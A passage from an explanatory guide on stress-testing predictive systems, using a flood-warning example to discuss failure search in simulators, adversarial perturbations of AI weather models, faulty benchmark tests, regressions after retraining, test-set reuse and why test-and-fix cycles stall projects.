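*D*(path 1, path 2) = (1/*n*) × the sum of |*c*₁ − *c*₂| over the *n* segments

With the same number of search rounds, the 25 failures now included four in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the rear car came too close to the front one. The other 15 were still cases of pedestrians walking into a car.

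To screen out unavoidable failures, the researchers used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules written as formulas for safe distances and braking. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the time. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the ordinary search mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. With this criterion, the car was partly at fault in every collision, and in most of them it broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

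The researchers tested the two repairs separately and left combining them for later. Both repairs also depend on the tester's judgement. The tester has to choose how hard a car should brake and how quickly it should react. Corso and colleagues assumed no reaction time, which suited their simulation but wouldn't suit a real car.

Forecasting has no equivalent of the highway code, but the tester can still ask whether anyone could have done better with the same data. If the duty officer's rule or an experienced forecaster would also have missed the flood, the failure reflects the limits of the gauges more than a fault in the new system, and may be a reason to buy another gauge. The differential search applies this filter automatically, but it would also discard failures that both systems share and a better design could avoid.

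### Simulator errors and cost

A search that rewards failure will exploit any mistake in the simulator that makes failure easier. The ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft before they receive an instruction, so Lee and colleagues point out that the sudden manoeuvres in their results are even rarer than their model implies. Every failure therefore needs to be checked, by an expert or in a more detailed simulator, before anyone changes the system in response. Simplifications can also hide failures. The sensors in the ACAS X simulator had no noise, so the search could not have found near collisions caused by noise, even though noise caused the most telling failure in the pedestrian study.

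More detailed simulators take longer to run. The differential study required 2,700 × 3,000 = 8.1 million search rounds in each direction, each with two simulators. If one round took an hour, each direction would take over 900 years on a single machine. A common compromise is to search in a fast, rough simulator, replay the failures in the detailed one, and search further only around those that recur. This saves most of the computing time but misses failures that appear only in the detailed simulator.

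### Small changes that distort a forecast

AI weather models are fast enough for researchers to search them directly for failures. Researchers have looked for the smallest change to the input that makes a forecast badly wrong, using the same kind of calculation that turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck show that very small changes to a weather model's starting data can distort its forecasts. They altered the starting data of GenCast, Google's AI ensemble model, by less than the amount they attribute to one of about a hundred weather satellites. For 100 large cities on dates in 2022, these changes on average made GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain two days later that its normal forecast did not contain. The changes could also hide real disasters. An altered forecast for Hurricane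 Katrina moved its landfall away from New Orleans, and one for Cyclone Amphan showed the storm raining itself out over the ocean.

FourCastNet, the model in the cyclone experiment, has a similar weakness. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered its temperature forecasts towards a chosen target, even when they changed only one variable or one region. In earlier tests, random noise in the starting data had barely changed its average forecast. A team that checks robustness only by adding random noise can therefore miss a serious weakness.

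Researchers have found the same problem in forecasts of ordinary time series. *INTARG* (2026) cites work in which changes too subtle to notice on a graph made forecasts much worse. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an attack that misleads forecasting systems built on language models, which is a concern for electricity companies that rely on meter readings.

The changes were small enough to be hard to detect, but the evidence that they could occur in nature is weak. Imgrund and colleagues call their changes indistinguishable from natural noise, and a statistical test under ideal conditions would have caught at most about 3% of them. That result doesn't show that the altered temperature, wind and pressure fit together as they would in a real atmosphere. Some of the resulting forecasts would also have made a forecaster suspicious. For the European heatwave of July 2006, the altered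 forecast had temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. Arif and colleagues describe their changes as physically realistic, but they only required values to stay within limits and vary smoothly. Changing temperature alone would normally upset its balance with pressure and wind.

In time series, an altered input can be implausible because it conflicts with other inputs. According to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), earlier attacks alter each input to the forecaster independently. A system that forecasts every hour from the past week's readings uses each reading many times, so these attacks would give Monday's noon reading a different value in every forecast. A faulty meter would record only one value for that reading.

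Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge further limits to the weather result as a security threat. The attacker needs the model's internal parameters, though developers publish these for many leading models. The researchers altered the finished grid of starting data, whereas a real attacker could alter only raw observations, which a weather service checks and blends with many others. The attacker would also have to keep tampering with the data, because services constantly issue new forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues nevertheless recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources are fully trustworthy. That goes further than their experiment supports, because they never passed a false observation through a working forecast system. The experiment does justify adding this kind of search to the stress tests.

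### A search that keeps the weather believable

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) presents a newer method that addresses both plausibility and the amount of computation required. It comes from research on weather control and looks for a change in the atmosphere that would weaken a coming rainstorm. The same calculation, with a different goal, can search for failures.

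GenCast produces each forecast by starting from random noise and refining it in 20 steps (in this set-up) into a state of the atmosphere that resembles those in its training data. Earlier attacks change the input data and keep adjusting that change until the forecast is wrong. Ueyama and colleagues instead nudge the forecast towards their goal during the refinement. The remaining steps then pull the result back towards weather like that in the training data.

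They compared the guided method with an adapted version of Imgrund and colleagues' attack on all 219 grid points where rainfall in 2022 passed an extreme threshold. The attack removed more rain, in some cases nearly all of it, but rainfall nearby did not increase. The guided method removed less, and rainfall in neighbouring areas went up, as it would if the storm had moved. It also changed the forecast for the rest of the world less, and took 8.4 seconds per event, compared with 14.1 for the attack.

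Ueyama and colleagues had to adapt the attack to a task it was not designed for, so the comparison may make their own method look better than it is. Their method is also circular, because GenCast itself supplies the standard of normal weather. If a model has learned too little about extreme storms, the refinement may pull the search away from the storms a tester most needs to try. The method also does not stop a search from finding the same failure repeatedly.

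A sensitive forecast may still be right, because small differences in the real atmosphere can also grow into large ones. To check, a tester can give the altered starting data to a physics-based model. If that model also forecasts the storm, the real weather may be just as sensitive, and the system should report a wide range of outcomes. If the storm appears only in the AI model, the tester has probably found a fault. Ueyama and colleagues tried their changes on other AI models, which takes less computing but is less conclusive, since models trained on the same past weather may share a fault.

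## Fixing a failure without causing others or wearing out the test

Suppose a search turns up a storm in which the flood-warning system gives a main-river town only two hours' notice. The natural reaction is to adjust the system until the warning comes in time. But the test may be wrong, or the adjustment may spoil forecasts that used to be right. A safer order of work is:

1. Reproduce the failure. Run the same version on the same inputs with the same random seed. If the warning now comes in time, the fault may lie in how the data arrived and not in the forecast.
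2. Check the test. Could this storm happen, is the recorded outcome right, and does the scoring match the release criterion?
3. Find the cause.
4. Decide whether to fix the system, limit its use or accept the failure.
5. Retest, both on the case that failed and on cases that used to pass.

In step 4, the team applies the hazard classes it assigned before testing. A late warning on the main river blocks release until the team fixes it. If the problem occurs only when one particular gauge is down, the team could limit use of the system by having a warden read the river there instead. Michigan's hospital limited use when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Fixing is often the best choice, but unlike limiting use, it changes the system, so it can damage forecasts that were fine before.

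### When the test is wrong

Step 2 comes before any diagnosis because faulty tests are common, even in test sets that many experts use. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks for comparing language models. In each task, a model must add a feature to an existing program, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

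The faults fell into four main groups, and each has an equivalent in forecasting.

| Fault in SWE-bench Pro | Equivalent in a test of the flood system |
|---|---|
| The test demands details that the task never mentioned | The test fails a forecast for missing the river's peak by 20 cm, although the criterion concerns only warning time |
| The task leaves out a requirement that the test checks | The test expects the system to allow for an open reservoir gate, but the inputs don't mention the gate |
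| The test checks too little, so an incomplete solution passes | The test accepts any warning on the day of the flood, even one that came after the road was under water |
| The task points towards the wrong behaviour | The file labels readings in feet as metres |

Faulty tests are especially common among the cases that a system keeps failing. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI abandoned that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it has now withdrawn that recommendation too.

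Faulty tests can also inflate a system's score. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and fail 19.7%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. A team that checks only the tests it fails will never find these faults, and every correction it makes will raise its score. It should therefore also check a sample of passes, and the checker should not know which version of the system passed. The team needs more than one checker because reviewers can disagree. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

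### Patching a case or repairing the cause

Suppose the test is sound, and the team traces the late warning to a frozen gauge that kept sending its last reading. The system treated the constant reading as a steady river level.

The quickest remedy is a patch, such as a rule that raises the forecast for that town whenever the gauge is below freezing. The system then passes the test on this storm, but it would still fail in the same way if a branch jammed a gauge in July or a gauge froze on another stretch of the river. A repair would make the system recognise any stuck gauge and ignore its readings. With a learned model, adding this one storm to the training data is likewise a patch, while adding many storms with different gauges stuck at different times may repair the cause.

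A team can check which of the two it has made. Before changing anything, it writes down other cases that should fail if its diagnosis is right, such as the jammed gauge in July, a gauge stuck at a high reading, or two gauges stuck at once, and runs the old version on them. If they don't fail, the diagnosis is probably wrong. If they do, the new version should pass all of them, including some that the fix's developer has not seen.

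A patch is still reasonable when the flood season starts next week, provided that someone records it as a patch and sets a date for replacing it. A repair also has risks, because it affects more cases. For example, if the system ignores every gauge whose reading has not changed for six hours, it will discard good readings throughout a dry summer, when the river is steady.

### New errors after retraining

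An engineer who changes a hand-written rule can usually trace which forecasts the rule affects. That is much harder with a neural network, because every forecast depends on the same large set of weights and retraining changes many of them. Retraining the network to handle stuck gauges can alter its forecast for a storm in which every gauge works. Even retraining on the same data can change some outputs, as happened with the copies of the kidney-injury model.

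Engineers call a case that an earlier version handled correctly and a later one gets wrong a *regression*. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, study regressions in image classifiers and call them *negative flips*. With *N* test cases,

negative flip rate = (number of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / *N*

A positive flip is a correction of an old mistake. The two rates determine the change in the error rate:

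new error rate = old error rate + negative flip rate − positive flip rate

A small improvement can therefore hide many new errors. Suppose the old flood system gave enough warning in 36 of the 40 main-river floods and the retrained one does so in 37. The retrained system may have corrected one miss and introduced none, or corrected three and introduced two. If either new miss is among the ten largest floods, the retrained system fails a criterion that the old one met.

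Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two versions had almost the same error rate, 30.2% and 30.3%, yet 6.4% of the test images went from right to wrong. If the versions' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 21%. Replacing the small network with a larger one cut the error rate by 4.4 percentage points. The larger network corrected errors on 9.3% of the images but introduced new ones on 4.9%, about one new error for every two corrections. Starting the new version from the old one's weights did not prevent new errors either.

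The researchers then tried several ways of training the small network to avoid them.

| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on cases that the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averages of 16 networks, old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Most people would first try giving extra weight to the cases that the old network got right, but this hardly helped. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. *Focal distillation* instead penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, and in this experiment the penalty was six times as heavy on cases that the old network got right. It removed more than half of the flips but slightly raised the error rate. Averaging 16 networks worked best because much of the random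 variation between them cancels out. Yan and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large systems, but a flood system that makes one forecast an hour could probably run all 16.

These rates come from old image classifiers. The rate for a flood or sepsis model could be quite different, so a team should count its own flips at every update. Rechecking only the borderline cases isn't enough, because in Yan and colleagues' tests the network tended to be unsure about the images that flipped, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a more recent attempt to reduce such flips.

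*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also make a model less robust, so that small changes to an input cause errors they did not cause before. Counting flips on ordinary cases can miss these errors, so the team has to repeat its stress tests as well as its accuracy test after an update. It can look for such cases automatically with the differential search used on aircraft advisories.

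### Choosing the best of twenty

Each retest also makes the test set a little less trustworthy, because its score overestimates performance once developers use it to choose between versions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the work ends. Teams that have to retest after every fix can rarely manage this. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, backs research into ways of approving changes tested on a reused dataset, because collecting new data for every small change is not always practical.

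The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. A team has 20 versions of a system, all equally good, and each will be right on 80% of new cases. It tries them all on the same 1,000 test cases. By chance, their scores will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 percentage points. The team will pick a version that seems to be right 82.4% of the time but will be right on only 80% of new cases. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of cases and versions.

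| Test cases | Inflation, best of 5 versions | Inflation, best of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 6 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, but versions of one system usually fail on many of the same cases. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The errors of the two small networks that Yan and colleagues trained on the same data had a correlation of about 0.7, which would reduce an inflation of 2.4 points to 1.3. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this effect.

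Another assumption, that all 20 versions existed before anyone saw a score, errs in the opposite direction. In a real project, the developers study one result before they build the next version. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that this is more dangerous because the test data then influence the design. At the extreme, a developer could add a special rule for every missed flood and score 100% on all 52 without getting any better at forecasting new floods.

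### The reusable holdout

One way to get more use out of a test set is to reveal less each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method called Thresholdout, or the *reusable holdout*. The developers never see the test set (the *holdout*). They submit a version to a program, which scores it on both the training data and the holdout and then follows two rules, which *Incorporating the reusable holdout to prevent overfitting* summarises:

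- If the two scores are close, the program reports the training score. The developers learn only that they have not overfitted noticeably.
- If the scores are further apart than a set threshold, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added.

With a threshold of four points, the test returns 84% for a version that scores 84% on the training data and 82% on the holdout. For a version that scores 91% and 81%, it might return 80.6%, which is the holdout score with noise added. The noise makes it hard to work out how any single case affected the answer, a property called *differential privacy*. According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), this protection holds even when one answer influences the next question.

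The inventors tested the idea on artificial data. An analyst picked variables that seemed related to the outcome, checking them against the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. When the data were pure noise, no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy, but the ordinary holdout gave this one a higher score. The score on the reusable holdout stayed near 50%. When the data contained a real pattern, the analyst still found it using the reusable holdout.

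*Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to AUROC, the usual measure for medical classifiers. The procedure, available as DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC*, lets developers score a changing classifier repeatedly on one fixed dataset. AUROC needs separate treatment because it compares pairs of patients, so a single patient can affect many comparisons. Among 1,000 patients of whom 70 have sepsis, each patient with sepsis is in one of every 70 pairs and can move the AUROC by up to 0.014, while a patient without sepsis can move it by only about 0.001. The noise has to hide the larger effect, so the number of patients with sepsis matters more than the total.

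For the same reason, the method is limited where failures are rare. In a set of 52 floods, each flood changes the score by almost two percentage points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most real improvements. The method also cannot help with diagnosis, because a team has to look at a missed flood to learn why the system missed it.

### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

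*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of reusing a test set, found surprisingly little harm in 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score every time they submit an entry, but the private scores decide the winner. If contestants had fitted their entries to the public cases, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

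Each contest had at least 1,000 entries, which gave entrants many chances to overfit the public test data. Yet public and private scores mostly agreed, typically differing by less than one percentage point among the best entries. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting reuse of test data makes results more reliable, and suggest that differences between the test data and the real world may be a more pressing problem.

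Other evidence points the same way, though less strongly. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found no substantial overfitting in six forecasting contests, perhaps because a falling public score warned contestants who had tuned too closely to their own validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic tuning of model settings. In most runs, the final settings did at least as well on new data as any chosen earlier, but in about 40% they did worse than an earlier choice.

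So a team with 100,000 ordinary days to test on can probably retest as often as it likes, but a team with a small set of serious cases can't. Small test sets were among the exceptions in the Kaggle study, and one of the contests with an unusually large gap had only 209 public cases. A hospital with thousands of patients may have only a few dozen who are relevant to a particular hazard, and the flood team has only 12 side-valley floods.

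Kaggle also protected its test sets in ways an ordinary project doesn't. Contestants saw a score but not the right answers, and did not know which cases were public. A team fixing a flood system, by contrast, has to read every miss.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the possible bias from reusing a test set is smaller when there are more classes. Learning that "no flood" is wrong reveals that the answer is "flood", whereas learning that a photograph is not a dog still leaves hundreds of possible labels.

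Finally, Kaggle contestants compete with each other, and all of them have tuned their entries to the same public cases. A release criterion usually compares the new system with a baseline that nobody has tuned, such as the duty officer's rule. Repeated testing does not raise that rule's score, so any inflation in the new system's score adds fully to its apparent advantage.

### Many small losses

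A system can also get worse over several updates, even when every test is fair and uses new data, if each update only has to be "not much worse" than the version before. Suppose the flood team accepts an update if it issues at most one more late warning than the previous version across the 40 main-river floods. The system starts with four late warnings, and the duty officer has seven. After four updates the system could have eight, one more than the officer, although every update passed.

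Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the latest approved one, which only had to be almost as good as an earlier one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. An update passed if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than five points.

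The simulated manufacturer alternated between proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on sensitivity and 1.25 better on specificity, and versions that did the reverse. Each step looks like a fair trade, but every two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

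In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Each update is compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

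Comparing a new version with the first one prevents the system from becoming worse than when it started, but lets it lose most of what it has gained since. Only the comparison with every approved version did well in both simulations. That rule also used stricter statistical tests to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 periods below 0.2.

The strict rule delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, it reached the same sensitivity as the lenient rule, but its average sensitivity along the way was 75.3% instead of 77.1%. It also relies on the version that is better today still being better next year. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the strict rule averaged 68.7%, less than the 71.2% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses that harder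 problem.

Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to produce a decline, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems decline. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), they claim only that rules which look harmless may allow a decline. The flood team can prevent this with little effort by keeping every approved version and running all of them, along with the duty officer's rule, on the same floods.

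### A plan for retesting

The team needs a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that it runs after every change. The suite should contain every failure found so far, the related cases used to check the diagnosis, and many ordinary cases that the system already gets right. The team compares versions case by case, and removes a case only if the test proves faulty, and records why. The flood team's 52 floods belong in this suite too, since the developers have studied them and a high score on them is now only weak evidence of how well the system will predict new floods.

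Requiring that no case in the suite ever get worse would be a mistake. If each of 100 cases independently had a 5% chance of getting worse, only about one retrained version in 170 would pass, and the team could keep retraining without making progress. A new error should stop an update if it concerns a hazard that blocks release. The team can set a limit on the number of less serious new errors.

A version that passes the regression suite can then be tested on a reserve of cases that the developers have never seen. For the flood system, these could be floods that have occurred since the backtest, or floods on similar rivers nearby. Someone outside the team should keep the reserve, use it only when a version is a serious candidate for release, and report only whether the version met each criterion. If the version fails and the developers need to see why, the cases they look at move into the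 regression suite, and new cases must be added to the reserve. A project with thousands of reserve cases could use the reusable holdout to check versions more often.

The team should also log every look at the reserve and at any other test set whose score it intends to quote. Each entry should record the date, the version, who looked, whether they saw a score or individual cases, and what they changed afterwards. Informal looks count too, such as a developer plotting a few reserve floods out of curiosity. The log helps a reviewer judge how far to trust the final score. If 20 versions were tried on the same 1,000 cases and the best one beat the baseline by two points, that whole lead could come from picking the luckiest version.

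## Why test-and-fix cycles stall projects

A project has *stalled* when its test-and-fix cycles continue but bring it no closer to meeting its release criteria. This can happen even to a team that keeps a regression suite and guards its reserve of unseen cases, if each week's tests find about as many new faults as the team fixes. The team may be slow to notice because everyone is busy and the list of completed fixes keeps growing.

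### Work that only looks finished

Researchers who study projects describe this with stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, like water in a bath, and a flow moves work from one stock to another. The standard model is the *rework cycle*, which Lyneis (2012) explains in *Project Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT. Its full form has four stocks: work to do, work done, undiscovered rework and known rework.

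When people complete a task correctly, it moves from "work to do" to "work done". When they get it wrong, it moves to "undiscovered rework" and stays there until a test, a colleague or a customer finds the error. It then becomes "known rework", and somebody does it again. Some corrections are also wrong, so a task can go through this cycle several times.

Reported progress exceeds real progress because teams can't yet distinguish undiscovered rework from finished work. Suppose the flood team has finished 80 of its 100 tasks and got 85% of them right. It will report that the project is 80% complete, but the true figure is 68%, and the team will have to redo the other 12 tasks later. Lyneis adds that most reporting systems overestimate real progress and discourage people from reporting rework.

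Errors also cause further errors. If the team misreads a gauge's units and then sets the alert threshold using those readings, it will have to redo both. In one of Lyneis's teaching examples, 40 people have 30 months to complete 1,000 tasks. Each person completes one task a month and normally gets 85% right. Dividing 1,000 by 0.85 gives 1,176 person-months, which is within the budget of 1,200, but the simulated project used 1,570. The division uses a constant 85%, whereas in the model the share of correct work falls when earlier errors remain hidden, when staff are under pressure and when many of them are new.

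### How many fixes it takes

Suppose each fix creates *p* new faults on average, and each of those needs a fix in turn. Clearing *N* faults then takes

*N* + *Np* + *Np*² + *Np*³ + … = *N* / (1 − *p*) fixes, if *p* is less than 1

| New faults per fix, *p* | Fixes needed to clear 100 faults |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | The team never finishes |

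A fix that doesn't work counts as one new fault, because the old fault still needs fixing. A small increase in *p* adds far more fixes when *p* is near 1 than when it is near 0. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 14 fixes, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500. If *p* is already high and a team's fixes get slightly worse, its completion date may therefore move from next month to next year.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but people who hurry make more mistakes. The next table uses invented figures for a team under increasing pressure. The number of open faults falls each week by the number of fixes times (1 − *p*).

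| Fixes per week | New faults per fix | Fall in open faults per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 17 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 8 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.20 | −8 |

A little pressure helps, but beyond 24 fixes a week, extra effort slows the project down, and beyond 36 it creates more work than it removes. The manager will probably respond to the growing backlog by asking for even more fixes.

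### The tipping point in a single project

Ford and Taylor (2006), in *Managing Tipping Point Dynamics in Single Development Projects*, built this feedback into a computer model. Staff check completed work, then redo and recheck the fraction *f* that fails. Each failure also creates *s* new pieces of work on average. For example, builders replacing a faulty column must first prop up the beam above it.

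For each piece checked, 1 − *f* pieces leave the project as finished, and *f* × *s* new pieces arrive. The backlog stays level when these are equal:

*fs* = 1 − *f*, or *f*(*s* + 1) = 1

The backlog shrinks if *f*(*s* + 1) is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so 1 is the *tipping point*. This quantity plays the same role as *p* in the formula for fixes. If 20% of the work fails and each failure creates one new piece, *f*(*s* + 1) is 0.4 and the project will finish. If the share that fails rises to 50%, the project makes no progress.

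Schedule pressure enters through

*f* = *f*₀ + *k* × (time needed / time available − 1)

where *f*₀ is the failure rate without pressure and *k* is how strongly pressure affects it. Ford and Taylor simulated a project that would take 25 weeks without pressure. With a deadline of 20 weeks it still finished, but with a deadline of 18 weeks the backlog grew until the project failed. They also found that a project could survive a temporary problem, or a moderately tight deadline, but not both. In that simulation the problem began in week 10 and ended in week 15. The project recovered for a while, but the extra backlog had increased the pressure, and from week 27 it lost ground for good.

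The researchers then tried to save that project. It finished if managers took three weeks instead of four to move staff where they were needed, if they forecast staffing needs four weeks ahead, or if they let the deadline move with the amount of work left. Cancelling enough faulty work helped too. Adding people was riskier, since newcomers who make mistakes can push the project past the tipping point faster. Of the quantities they varied, the basic failure rate *f*₀ had the largest effect on how close the project came to tipping, followed by *s*. A team can lower *s* by dividing the system into parts it can change separately.

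The exact deadlines are unreliable because Ford and Taylor had too little data to fit the model to a real project and chose plausible values instead. Their formula also makes pressure rise steeply as the time available approaches zero, which may exaggerate how suddenly a project fails. *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* (2006), a journal version of the work, likewise measures robustness only for a simple simulated project.

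Ford and Taylor's real data come from American nuclear power stations. Of 1,370 progress reports on 52 plants under construction between 1977 and 1982, 37% showed no net progress since the previous report, and another 5% showed a decline. A tipping point would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Safety rules kept changing, and they report that work at the Watts Bar plant stopped for five years from 1980. Their chart of Watts Bar ends in 1982, so the stoppage alone could explain its flat final stretch.

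The Limerick 2 reactor in Pennsylvania shows that a stalled project can recover. When building resumed in 1986 after a halt of more than three years, the contractor used a new design that needed fewer pipe supports. It hired engineers and planners a year before it expanded the construction workforce, and put design engineers on every shift. The reactor was ready in 1989. These measures reduced the amount of work and the number of mistakes, though one project can't show which mattered most.

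### Firefighting spreads to the next project

In product development, *firefighting* means pulling staff off planned work to solve problems found late. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) argue in *Past the Tipping Point* that this can damage a whole series of projects. They began with case studies of four American manufacturers, then followed three years of product launches at one of them and spent over 15 months on site.

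Their model has two products in development at any time. One is a year from launch. The other is two years from launch, the stage at which staff should be finding out what customers need and whether the technology works. If the nearer product runs into trouble, managers move engineers to it from the later one. The later product then enters its final year with less groundwork and more faults, so managers move engineers to it from the product after that.

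In the simulation, a company that does 60% of its planned groundwork one year does about 75% the next year and nearly all of it the year after. A company that starts at 40% drops to about 25% the next year and eventually does none. A single year with 20% too much work lowers quality temporarily, while a single year with 25% too much lowers it permanently.

Managers may not connect the damage to the rescue, because the rescued product launches on time and the damage appears in later years. By then, managers can see engineers skipping the groundwork and tend to blame them for it. Repenning and colleagues also describe companies that promote people for last-minute rescues, which gives employees little reason to prevent the problems.

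The next product a team builds after a predictive system is usually a new version of that system. If the people who should be checking the training data for version 2 spend the year patching version 1, version 2 will start with hidden faults of its own.

Adding more tests late can make this worse. In *Why Firefighting Is Never Enough*, Black and Repenning simulated a company that designs 750 parts a year and makes mistakes three times as often on parts it designs in the final year. They overloaded the company for one year and tried several remedies.

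| Policy | Result after the overload |
|---|---|
| Build the test prototype earlier or later | Quality still fell permanently; the timing changed only how fast |
| Fix only the most important 20% of faults | Slightly better in the long run, but the company could still get stuck |
| Postpone unfinished parts six months before launch | Quality held up, but the company delivered a shrinking share of its plan |
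| Cancel unfinished parts six months before launch | Recovery, but only partial if the overload exceeded about 70% |
| Cancel unfinished parts 12 months before launch | Full and lasting recovery |

In another simulation, the company dropped its prototypes and let engineers test only when they had nothing else to do. Quality fell much further at first but always recovered, because nobody found the late faults and so engineers moved on to next year's parts, where they made fewer mistakes. Black and Repenning don't recommend this, and for a flood or sepsis alert it would be reckless. But the simulation shows that late tests add work when it takes the most effort, so they help only if the plan includes time to deal with the faults they reveal.

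Their model tolerates an overload of nearly 40%, while the simpler model fails between 20% and 25%, so neither figure is a safe limit for a real team. Both papers advise companies to take on only as many projects as their staff can handle and to cancel weak work early. Repenning and colleagues also recommend leaving some staff time unassigned. The flood team, for example, could cancel work early by deciding a year before launch to leave the side valley on the old procedure, which would save the team months of work on forecasts it may never use.

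### Stuck at 90%

A project with the *90% syndrome* gets to about 90% complete on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice the planned time. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) quote a senior manager as saying, "We can tell you how long it will take, plus or minus a project." The manager's company took 225% of the projected time on average.

They describe two computer chips with the code names Rattlesnake and Python. In both cases progress had slowed well before 90%.

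| | Rattlesnake | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 34 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Apparently complete at the deadline | 79% | 73% |
| Actual duration | 81 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Time for the remaining work | 47 weeks | 30 weeks |

Rattlesnake's planners had not allowed for any repeated work. Tests of the first prototype found major problems in the design, and tests of the second found more. Each time, engineers had to correct the design, redo the layout, make new masks (the stencils for printing a chip) and build another prototype before they could test again. A predictive system has the same problem if it needs retraining and a full backtest after each change. If that takes three weeks, four rounds of fixing faults found late add 12 weeks, however quickly the developers write each fix.

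Ford and Sterman's model simulates a project with several phases, such as design and prototype testing. Later phases can start before earlier ones finish, and errors go back to the phase where they were made. Increasing the overlap between phases by half shortened the simulated project by 22%, but errors in the finished product rose from 5% to 6.7% of the work. A second increase of the same size saved only another 6%. With more overlap, people build on unchecked work and discover its errors later.

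The model reproduced Python's delay even with ample staff, which suggests that more people would not have solved the problem. But the researchers estimated the model's settings partly from interviews with Python's own staff, so the close match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a different project would be. The staff also disagreed about how many specifications designers needed before they could start. The marketing representative and the chip's architect believed a few were enough, while the designers said they needed most of them.

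### From construction sites to machine learning

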